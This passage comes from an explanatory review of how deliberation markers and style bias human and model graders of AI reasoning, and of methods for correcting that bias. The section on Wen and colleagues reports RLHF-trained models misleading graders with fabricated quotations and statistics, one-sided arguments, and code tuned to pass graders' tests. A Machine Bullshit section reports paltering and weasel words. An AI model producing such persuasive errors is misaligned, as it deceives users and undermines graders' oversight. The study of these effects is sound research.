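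Actual models shift in this direction. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training, using prompts that asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty. The original models produced more hedges than boosters, while those trained with RLHF produced more boosters than hedges. GPT-3 gives better evidence of RLHF's effect, because one version was fine-tuned on instructions without RLHF and still favoured hedges. The Llama 2 comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

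RLHF increased boosters even though graders showed no preference for them. A possible reason is that many of the prompts asked the models to express a level of certainty. A plain statement wouldn't have satisfied that request, so a model that had learned to avoid hedges would have had to use boosters.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If graders reward how an answer sounds, training on their choices could make wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to grade a model's output before and after training.

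In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader around 15 minutes, so the graders could consult the story but not read it in full. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

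In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. Nobody judged the same question twice, and the researchers didn't tell graders whether the model produced an output before or after training.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's earlier judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other was general and based on ordinary users' choices between chatbots in Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which was roughly what graders had checked in a pilot study.

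| Task and reward | Grading errors before | Grading errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, graders ended up doing worse than chance.

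Training also raised the share of all outputs that graders approved by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share that was correct hardly changed. If about half of the reading answers and a third of the programs were correct throughout, acceptance of wrong outputs rose by roughly 17 to 22 points. Acceptance of correct outputs fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward and barely changed in the other two cases. Graders who had only become more lenient would have accepted more correct outputs too, so the training seems to have made it harder for graders to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

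Reduced effort by graders doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of graders, depending on the task and reward, so a few easily misled people can't explain it either. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

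### What changed in the outputs

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the graders' comments to find out why the wrong answers were convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a general argument for the wrong option. After training, it supported the same option with invented quotations full of figures about the British and Australian economies. A grader agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

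Both versions opened with the same hedge, "I think Answer B is right", so in this example the persuasion came from the made-up evidence.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which graders noticed. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong option, sometimes by quoting selected passages from the story or making a subtle error about cause and effect.

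After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Graders therefore relied more on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the grader's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that graders look for first.

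These results don't isolate the effect of deliberation markers, because evidence, consistency and the choice of mistakes all changed together, and the study did not report separate effects for hedges, numbered steps or reconsideration cues. The study shows how training could exploit graders who can't check an answer, but not that it does so through these markers.

### Doubts about the training setup

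In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. They found in the code that the model being trained received only the beginning of each story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question.

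The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Training of this kind can't teach a model to be correct, and it rewards the model for being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

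They then repeated the training with the general type of reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original setup. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, and the newer model or the added reasoning must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

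According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. This is partly right, since a person with three minutes can't read a 5,000-token story either. But a hurried grader can still look up a quotation, and these reward models couldn't. The original paper doesn't mention that the models lacked the text, and presents its setup as standard practice.

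The critique weakens the general claim about RLHF more than it weakens the measurements of people. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the grading, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. No one measured how convincing the remaining mistakes were once accuracy had reached 72%. A more accurate model could still make persuasive mistakes, and graders would have fewer chances to learn to distrust it.

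These criticisms apply less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the programs. But the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for graders to read.

### Vague wording after training

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

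Weasel words, the fourth kind of language that increased, are vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid commitment. This increase can be consistent with the evidence that RLHF discourages hedges, because a word such as "may" can either admit uncertainty or avoid commitment. A reader who sees "I'm not sure" learns that the model may be wrong, while a vague claim that a product "may offer many benefits" can sound like a recommendation. Graders who penalise admissions of ignorance could therefore still reward vague claims. Counting both kinds of phrase in the same model's output before and after training would show whether one replaces the other.

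## Grading with the reasoning style hidden or rewritten

If a model can learn through training to use phrases that graders like, developers have a reason to hide those phrases from graders. They can hide the reasoning, rewrite it in neutral language, withhold the model's name, or change the questions that graders answer. Researchers have tried most of these methods, but often on model judges, and rarely to find out how deliberation markers affect people.

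### Grading the final answer alone

The simplest method is to show graders only the final answer, next to a reference answer that someone has already checked. For the coat problem, they see £96 beside £100 and mark it wrong. The model's wording can't influence them because they never read it.

Hiding the reasoning trace works only when graders have a reference answer. Without one, it takes away evidence as well as style, and people in the exam study by Palod and colleagues who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Reference answers can also contain mistakes, as Pandey and colleagues found with their answer keys.

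Answer-only grading also passes bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a solution works out the original price like this: "A 20% discount means £20 off. 80 + 20 = 100. The coat cost £100." The answer is correct, but the solution treats a percentage as a number of pounds. For a coat that costs £40 after the discount, the same method would give £60 instead of £50. Graders who need to know whether the reasoning is sound have to read it, as they do for a mathematical proof, where the reasoning is the answer.

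As a compromise, graders can first judge the answer without the trace, ideally after trying the problem themselves, and then read the trace and judge again. On problems with known answers, comparing the two verdicts shows when the trace helped graders correct a mistaken verdict and when it led them to accept a wrong answer they had rejected.

Showing graders the trace only after they give a first verdict is still only a proposal, but two related experiments suggest how it could fail. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning swayed participants even though they had first judged each candidate alone, so a first verdict may offer little protection against persuasion. Some graders may also keep their first verdict when the trace proves it wrong, as people often rejected correct advice in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed.

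### Rewriting the reasoning in neutral language

A neutral rewrite lets graders read the steps without the deliberation markers. The procedure has five stages:

1. Split the solution into separate claims and calculations, and record which are wrong.
2. Restate each one plainly, without hedges, boosters or reconsideration cues.
3. Give all the solutions the same layout and similar sentence lengths.
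4. Compare the rewrite with the original list to confirm that every claim and error has survived.
5. Show the solutions to graders in random order and ask whether each one is correct.

The record of errors should go to the checker, not the rewriter, who might otherwise fix a mistake or draw attention to it. Here is the procedure applied to a flawed solution to the coat problem.

| Original | Content | Neutral rewrite |
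|---|---|---|
| "To undo a 20% discount, I think you add 20%." | Wrong method, with a hedge | Adding 20% undoes a 20% discount. |
| "80 × 1.2 = 98." | Multiplication slip | (left out) |
| "Wait, let me reconsider: 80 × 1.2 is 96." | Correction of the slip | 80 × 1.2 = 96. |
| "So the coat clearly cost £96." | Wrong answer, with a booster | The coat cost £96. |

The rewrite keeps the faulty method and the wrong answer. It leaves out the slip because the model withdrew it, which is reasonable if graders are judging the finished solution. If they are judging the whole trace, the slip has to stay, perhaps as "First result: 98. Second result: 96." Researchers need to decide whether to keep withdrawn slips before they see any ratings.

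von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used a similar procedure for another purpose. They altered models' unfinished reasoning to see whether the models could still reach the right answer. For one alteration, a second model reworded everything written so far, with instructions to preserve every piece of information and the order of the steps. GPT-5.1 then compared 100 reworded traces from each subject with the originals, and judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of science traces, 93% of mathematics traces and 92% of logic traces.

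The rewording removed many signs of doubt, although the instructions didn't ask for that. A classifier flagged about 15.3% of sentences in the unaltered traces as expressing doubt about earlier reasoning, compared with 6.8% in the reworded ones. The true figure for the reworded traces may be lower, because the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sentences in a validation test. It was designed to detect signs that earlier steps were wrong or irrelevant, so its counts don't show how many hedges such as "probably" survived.

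The models' accuracy fell more consistently when they continued from reworded reasoning than after any other alteration. Von Recum and colleagues think the models lost a signal that helps them correct themselves. That is a good reason to rewrite a solution only after the model has finished it, instead of telling the model to reason without words like "wait".

### When the rewriter repairs the mistake

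A rewriting model may correct the solution without marking the change. If "add 20%" becomes "divide by 0.8", graders will accept a solution that was wrong before the rewrite. Smaller changes can have the same effect, such as turning the false claim that adding 20% gives the original price into the true claim that it gives a rough estimate.

von Recum and colleagues didn't test for this, because they used only problems that the models had solved correctly. Their instructions also told the rewriter that it was an expert mathematician and supplied the problem, which might encourage it to repair a flawed solution.

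Even a low rate of repair can distort a study. If graders accept 75% of correct solutions and 54% of wrong ones once the markers are removed, but the rewriter repairs 7% of the wrong ones, graders will appear to accept 0.93 × 54% + 0.07 × 75%, or about 55.5%, of wrong solutions. If removing the markers really lowered acceptance of wrong solutions by 5 points, from 59% to 54%, the study would find a drop of only about 3.5 points. A checker who finds no repairs in 100 flawed solutions can be 95% confident only that the repair rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 solutions with no repairs.

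The checkers need testing too, because one that catches obvious changes may still be unreliable on subtle ones. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models look for factual changes in rewritten consumer complaints. They flagged 98% and 99% of deliberate changes to important facts. Among rewrites meant to preserve the facts, one model flagged 3.3% as materially changed and the other 11.7%, and they agreed only slightly more than chance about which ones.

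People can check the rewrites instead. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a 2026 study of how model judges rate research ideas, two annotators compared 320 rewritten ideas with their originals. They settled disagreements without seeing the judges' ratings, so those ratings couldn't influence which rewrites they approved.

### New style and lost information

A rewriter also has its own habits. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters compared 80 GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick rewrites of scientific abstracts with the originals. They noted changes in content, such as added interpretation and dropped details, as well as habits of style. Using one rewriter for every solution at least subjects them all to the same habits.

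Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting a text twice can cancel such side effects, but they assume that an accidental change affects the score equally whether or not the text has the feature under study. That may not hold here. If repairing a mistake raises the rating of a confident solution more than that of a hesitant one, the effects won't cancel.

Stricter rewriting is not always better, because it can remove content along with style. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives instructions for rewriting peer-review comments to hide whether a person or an AI contributed them. One set bans hedges and aims for sentences of 12 to 25 words. A second set allows only statements of fact, so a suggestion that researchers should add ablations (experiments that remove part of a system) becomes a statement that the reviewed paper has none. This leaves the facts much the same but removes the reviewer's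 recommendation.

Giving responses the same formatting may matter less for human judges than for model judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, which is too close to 50% to show a preference in such a small sample. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

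Removing hedges can also discard real information, since hedged traces are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Researchers could store the hedges separately and use them after grading to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Or they could show graders every hedge in the same form, such as "doubt expressed about step 1", though graders might penalise that as well.

### What happens when people grade rewritten text

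Human experts have graded rewritten text in at least one large study. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals written by experts with those written by an AI. They worried that small differences in style would affect the ratings, so they had a language model put every proposal into the same style and format. The first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. The 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

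In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An obvious difference in style therefore probably doesn't explain why reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. But nobody reviewed the original versions, so the study can't show whether rewriting changed the ratings, and novelty has no answer key to check the ratings against.

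Rewriting can easily change content. Si and colleagues instructed the rewriter to preserve the exact meaning of each idea, but also to replace any version of the Claude or LLaMA models with the latest one. They made that change on purpose and applied it to all the proposals. In a solution to a mathematics problem, swapping one detail for another could create or remove an error.

The best test of whether neutral rewriting reduces bias used AI decision-makers. Priest used complaints rewritten in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. GPT-4o-mini offered slightly better remedies when a complaint sounded as if it came from someone with a college education or higher social status. Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision reduced the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%, measured on a three-level scale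 of remedies. The model still responded about as strongly to changes in the facts.

The improvement looks smaller when measured by who received money. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the social status gap only from 0.80 to 0.42. In a second AI system, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did better. It also didn't detectably reduce how much decisions varied between versions of the same complaint. A rewrite that removes one bias can evidently introduce another, and researchers have to measure the result for each group of graders.

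To test neutral rewriting on people, researchers would give graders original and rewritten solutions whose correctness is known. Rewriting works if graders accept fewer wrong solutions and just as many correct ones. It could also make graders less accurate by removing a useful hint, since a long trace full of abandoned approaches suggests that the answer is wrong.

### Separate scores for accuracy and style

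Developers can also leave the text unchanged and ask graders more specific questions about it. A grader who dislikes clumsy writing can then score the language low without lowering the accuracy score.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some were correct, some contained small or serious factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

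The graders were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and the models GPT-4 and Claude 1. They compared answers two at a time. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected score of answer A against answer B is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a tie counts as half a win. In a second round, crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 compared answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

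Length had a strong effect on overall ratings. GPT-4 rated long answers with several small factual errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096, which gives the flawed answers an expected score of 65% against the correct ones. The table gives the same calculation for each group, for both the overall rating and the separate accuracy rating.

| Graders | Expected score of the flawed long answer, overall | Expected score of the flawed long answer, accuracy only |
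|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 60% |
| Experts | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

Asking about accuracy solved the problem for GPT-4 and also stopped it from ranking answers with serious factual errors above accurate answers with bad grammar. Crowdworkers still favoured the long, flawed answers, and experts still rated the two about equally. Experts noticed errors more often than crowdworkers did, but their ratings are imprecise because the first round included only 200 expert comparisons.

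The procedure also changed differently for people and for GPT-4. GPT-4 judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent requests. People gave all three ratings in one interface, where their opinion of an answer's language could easily affect their accuracy rating. Having a different grader give each rating would prevent that, but it wouldn't make them check the facts, as Hosking and colleagues found with their separate group of error-checkers.

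Wu and Aji recommend separate scores and advise caution with crowdworkers. They tested separate scores with human graders, and the results were disappointing. However, their experiment varied length and language mistakes and did not include hedges or reconsideration cues.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Graders may trust an answer more or less because of who they think wrote it. Developers can hide model names from them, as Wu and Aji did, and avoid saying whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

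This information can strongly affect model judges' ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on topics such as vaccination and Taiwan. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others named a type of person or an AI as the source.

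Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Agreement fell when the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. In one case, it gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was a person from China. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the study, suggests asking a model for its judgement both with and without the source.

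People also react to the source. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

| Labels on the passages | People chose the AI's passage | Models chose the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
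| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the choices of 13 models by 34.3 points. Hiding the source clearly changes how people judge style, but its effect on how they judge correctness is less clear, since a reader can check a calculation but not a literary effect.

Removing the label doesn't stop people from guessing whether an AI wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked people whether a person or an AI had written justifications for moral and other choices. Participants guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. Length, typing errors and words such as "I" affected both their guesses and their agreement.

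Reasoning traces probably make the source even easier to identify, because few people write "Hmm, wait" dozens of times in a solution. Hiding the source of a raw trace may therefore also require rewriting it in a neutral style. For preference data, where both responses usually come from AI models, the main danger is that graders recognise a particular model and favour it.

### Marking one step at a time

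A marking scheme lists what a solution must contain and how many points each part is worth. For the coat problem, it might give one point each for recognising that £80 is 80% of the original price, dividing 80 by 0.8, and reaching the answer of £100. The solution that adds 20% scores zero, however carefully its author seems to reconsider. The solution that adds £20 scores one point for its answer, although it would pass if graded on the answer alone.

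Human judges used this kind of marking in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Before grading, the evaluators wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem and checked the solutions it was based on. Judges worked independently, and each solution was graded twice. They had to explain every point they gave and record where the reasoning first went wrong. These requirements make it harder to reward a proof for sounding competent, though the study didn't compare these marks with marks given without a scheme.

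The grading scheme also needs a rule for false starts. A rubric in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), written for a model judge, gives full marks to a complete and correct proof even if it follows failed attempts. However, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its automatic grader sometimes gave a correct proof almost no points because of earlier mistakes, while human graders looked only at the final argument.

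That paper also suggests why a reference solution is useful. Of the 20 cases where grades differed most, each by at least four points, 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and basic logical errors. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that model graders agreed more closely with human grades when they used reference solutions to build a separate grading scheme for each problem.

A marking scheme can still reward style if it includes a point for something like "clear verification". Even without such a point, style may affect how a judge applies the scheme. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested model judges that used lists of criteria and found that their accuracy generally fell when the worse response was made longer or given markdown. Marking schemes are also hard to apply to valid solutions that take an unexpected route, and they require a lot of expert time. People already grade with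 them, but no one has measured how well they protect human graders from the influence of deliberation markers.

### Checking a proof by computer

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, gives the strongest protection against being swayed by reasoning style. The model writes its claim and proof in a programming language with exact rules, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before. It ignores comments, so writing "wait, let me reconsider" in one doesn't affect the result.

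The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If p is the original price of the coat, the right statement is

if 0.8 × p = 80, then p = 100.

A model that misunderstands discounts might instead write

if p = 80 × 1.2, then p = 96.

The second statement is true, and the checker will accept a proof of it, but it answers the wrong question. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. A person therefore has to check that the statement and its definitions match the original problem.

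The formal statement is much shorter to read than a long proof, but a person still has to judge whether it matches the intended claim, and wording could influence that judgement. A confident explanation beside the code might persuade a reader that it matches. Graders could avoid this by judging the formal statement before they read any explanation, or an expert could write the statement before the model starts work. These precautions are proposals, and the effect of deliberation markers on this kind of check is unknown. Formal checking also works only for claims that can be stated exactly, which rules out most of the advice and opinion that graders compare for preference data.

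## Correcting scores and reward models for style

Hiding or rewriting the reasoning only helps if developers do it before people grade. Many developers instead use choices people have already made after reading ordinary responses. They can still correct for style when they turn those choices into a ranking, when they train a reward model on them, or by editing the reward model after training.

### Giving style its own term

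When people compare the outputs of two AI models, the Bradley–Terry model explains their choices by the difference between the two models' scores. Regression control adds a term for style:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β·(s_A − s_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, s_A and s_B are the numbers of deliberation markers in their responses, and β is the advantage that each extra marker gives. (An earlier formula used β for a different quantity, the strength of RLHF training.) Developers estimate β and the scores together, then rank the models by r alone. The ranking predicts how the models would compare if their responses contained the same number of markers.

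Suppose model A often writes "wait, let me reconsider" and model B rarely does. In 200 of their 1,000 contests, the two responses have the same number of markers, and A wins 45% of the time. In the other 800, A's response has two more markers, and A wins 60%.

- Without the style term, A wins 57% of all contests and leads by ln(57 ÷ 43), or about 0.28.
- With equal markers, r_A − r_B = ln(45 ÷ 55), or about −0.20.
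- With two extra markers, −0.20 + 2β = ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, so β is about 0.30.

The correction moves A from 0.28 ahead of B to 0.20 behind. This correction depends on the 200 contests in which A and B used the same number of markers. If A had always used two more markers than B, we couldn't tell from the results whether A won because of its markers or its answers.

A simple count also treats all markers alike. A single β for all hedges would be crude, because people in the reliance experiment reacted very differently to "likely" and "probable".

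### Style control on a public leaderboard

The best-known use of this method is on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced "style control" for the length of a response and its numbers of headings, lists and bold elements.

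For each feature, LMSYS calculates (A − B) ÷ (A + B), where A and B are the values for the two responses, and then normalises the result. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much less when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) than when they have 40 and 20 (0.33).

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer would win 56% of contests between equally good models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long responses tend to contain more lists. A term for the word "wait" would pick up the effect of length in the same way if the formula had no term for length.

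The correction changed some ranks considerably.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

These changes show that the ranking depended on features correlated with length and formatting, but not that the new ranking is more accurate, because the votes aren't checked against correct answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which covers a rival leaderboard, also describes strong preferences for longer and formatted responses.

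In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the style controls, with a language model rating each response's tone from very negative to very positive. Positive tones had small positive coefficients, and negative tones mostly had negative ones. Responses with a negative tone beat neutral ones only 36% of the time. But LMArena's example of a negative tone is a dismissive, wrong answer to a riddle, so voters may have been reacting to mistakes as well as tone.

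A language model could rate hedging or signs of reconsideration in the same way. Neither of Arena's lists of style features includes them, but outside researchers could add them because LMArena has published its ranking code and a dataset of votes.

Anyone correcting for style would need to estimate its effects separately for different uses. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes about search results differently from votes about ordinary chat. In August 2025, Arena therefore returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

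### When markers come with better answers

The earlier example assumed that A's extra markers won votes only because of how they sounded. But A might write "wait" when it finds a mistake and then fix it. In that case, A would win 60% of those contests because its answers are better, and the style correction would penalise A for checking its work. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a chain-of-thought explanation may make a response both longer and better.

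Graders tend to mark down hedged answers, so β would be negative for hedging and the correction would raise the scores of models that hedge. But hedged answers are wrong more often, so some of the penalty is reasonable, and removing all of it would give models credit for answers that graders were right to doubt.

In May 2026, Arena also added a term to correct for voters' tendency to favour the response on the left in one type of contest. If the site assigns sides at random, the left-hand response is no better on average, so this correction doesn't have the same problem of removing credit for quality.

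Developers could get closer to this ideal for deliberation markers in two ways. On questions with known answers, they could add a term for whether each response is correct, so that β measures the effect of markers when responses are equally correct. Or they could measure β in an experiment with content-matched pairs and use that value in the formula instead of estimating it from ordinary votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

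### Adding pairs to the training data

A developer who trains a reward model can add examples in which wording doesn't track quality, such as pairs with the same content labelled as ties. In the earlier coat example, graders' 60-to-40 preference for an empty second look over the plain version led the reward model to add 0.41 points. If the developer adds 100 ties between the same two versions, the longer one has 110 wins out of 200, counting each tie as half a win, and the bonus falls to ln(110 ÷ 90), or 0.20. With 900 ties it falls to 0.04, so adding ties reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

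Another option is to train the model to reject wrong answers that have an attractive style. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* after measuring 12 kinds of bias in model judges. To measure the effect of confident wording, they took pairs of responses that people had compared and had a language model remove assertive phrases from the better response and add them to the worse one. They also repeated the earlier test that puts a "wait" phrase between two responses, this time with the better response always first.

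The table shows how often each change turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Confident wording | "Wait" phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 13.5% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% | 15.2% |

Some of these reversals are probably noise. Across all 12 biases, the changes turned 384 of Claude's verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. As in the earlier test, the researchers didn't try a neutral phrase in place of "wait". They also couldn't test the phrase on reward models, because it goes between responses and reward models score each response separately.

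For the training data, GPT-4o wrote new wrong answers that displayed a chosen feature. For a user who wanted a "spooky" 2 plus 2, it wrote that the answer was "undoubtedly 666". GPT-4o then checked that the original response was still better than the new one, which removed 11.9% of the examples. Two doctoral students reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and judged that the original was still better in 96%.

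The next table compares reward models with ordinary training and with the new method, averaged over the nine biases that apply to them.

| Reward model and training | Right verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new method | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
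| Llama 3.1 8B, new method | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the added examples, which alone reduced Qwen's 33.3% to 14.4%. The rest came from a training objective that compares the better response with several worse ones at once. In a judge that writes out its verdict, the figure fell from 20.7% to 10.8%. Zhou and colleagues don't report a separate result for the "wait" phrase after training, so it is unclear whether the judges learned to ignore it.

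The last two columns suggest that the reward models learned to penalise attractive stylistic features rather than ignore them. A judge that ignored style should do about equally well on the original and altered pairs, but these models did 5.0 and 6.5 points better on the altered ones. The altered pairs don't seem to be easier, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, a strong reward model from another developer, was slightly less accurate on them (81.5% against 83.0%). A more likely explanation is that the added examples put the attractive features only in wrong answers. Adding correct answers with the same features might prevent this penalty.

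Too many added examples can also harm a judge's general ability. When Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of added to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 4:4, the written-verdict judge's score on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### A target order for hedged answers

A reward model that ignores hedges would give "I think it's £100" the same score as "It's £100". Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a different goal for a reward model that can tell right from wrong on the task:

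r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

For the coat problem, a plain £100 should score highest, then a hedged £100, a hedged £96 and finally a plain £96. A reward model that ignores hedges meets this condition only weakly, because it ties the first two answers and the last two. To break the ties correctly, a hedge must lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. No fixed bonus or penalty for hedging can do both, so regression control can't produce this order.

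Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all five usually scored answers without hedges higher, even when those answers were wrong. On average, the models' accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't.

To correct this, they looked for hedging in the models' internal activity. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for hundreds of pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They averaged the lists for each version, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed it from every response:

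h_new = h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove.

If each answer is represented by just two numbers, a plain answer might be (1, 2) and its hedged version (4, 2). They differ only in the first number, so p is (1, 0). With α = 1, both answers become (0, 2) and get the same score.

Real pairs don't fit this pattern exactly. If the final step from h to the score is linear, as it is in most reward models, removing p makes the average effect of the hedge zero on the examples used to find p, but a hedge can still raise the scores of some answers and lower the scores of others.

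The table shows the results on school mathematics problems, averaged over the five models.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | 7.6% | 56.3% |
| Plain correct answer beats hedged correct one, when the model already knew the answer | 95.7% | 67.1% |
| Plain correct answer beats hedged correct one, when it didn't | 92.0% | 48.7% |

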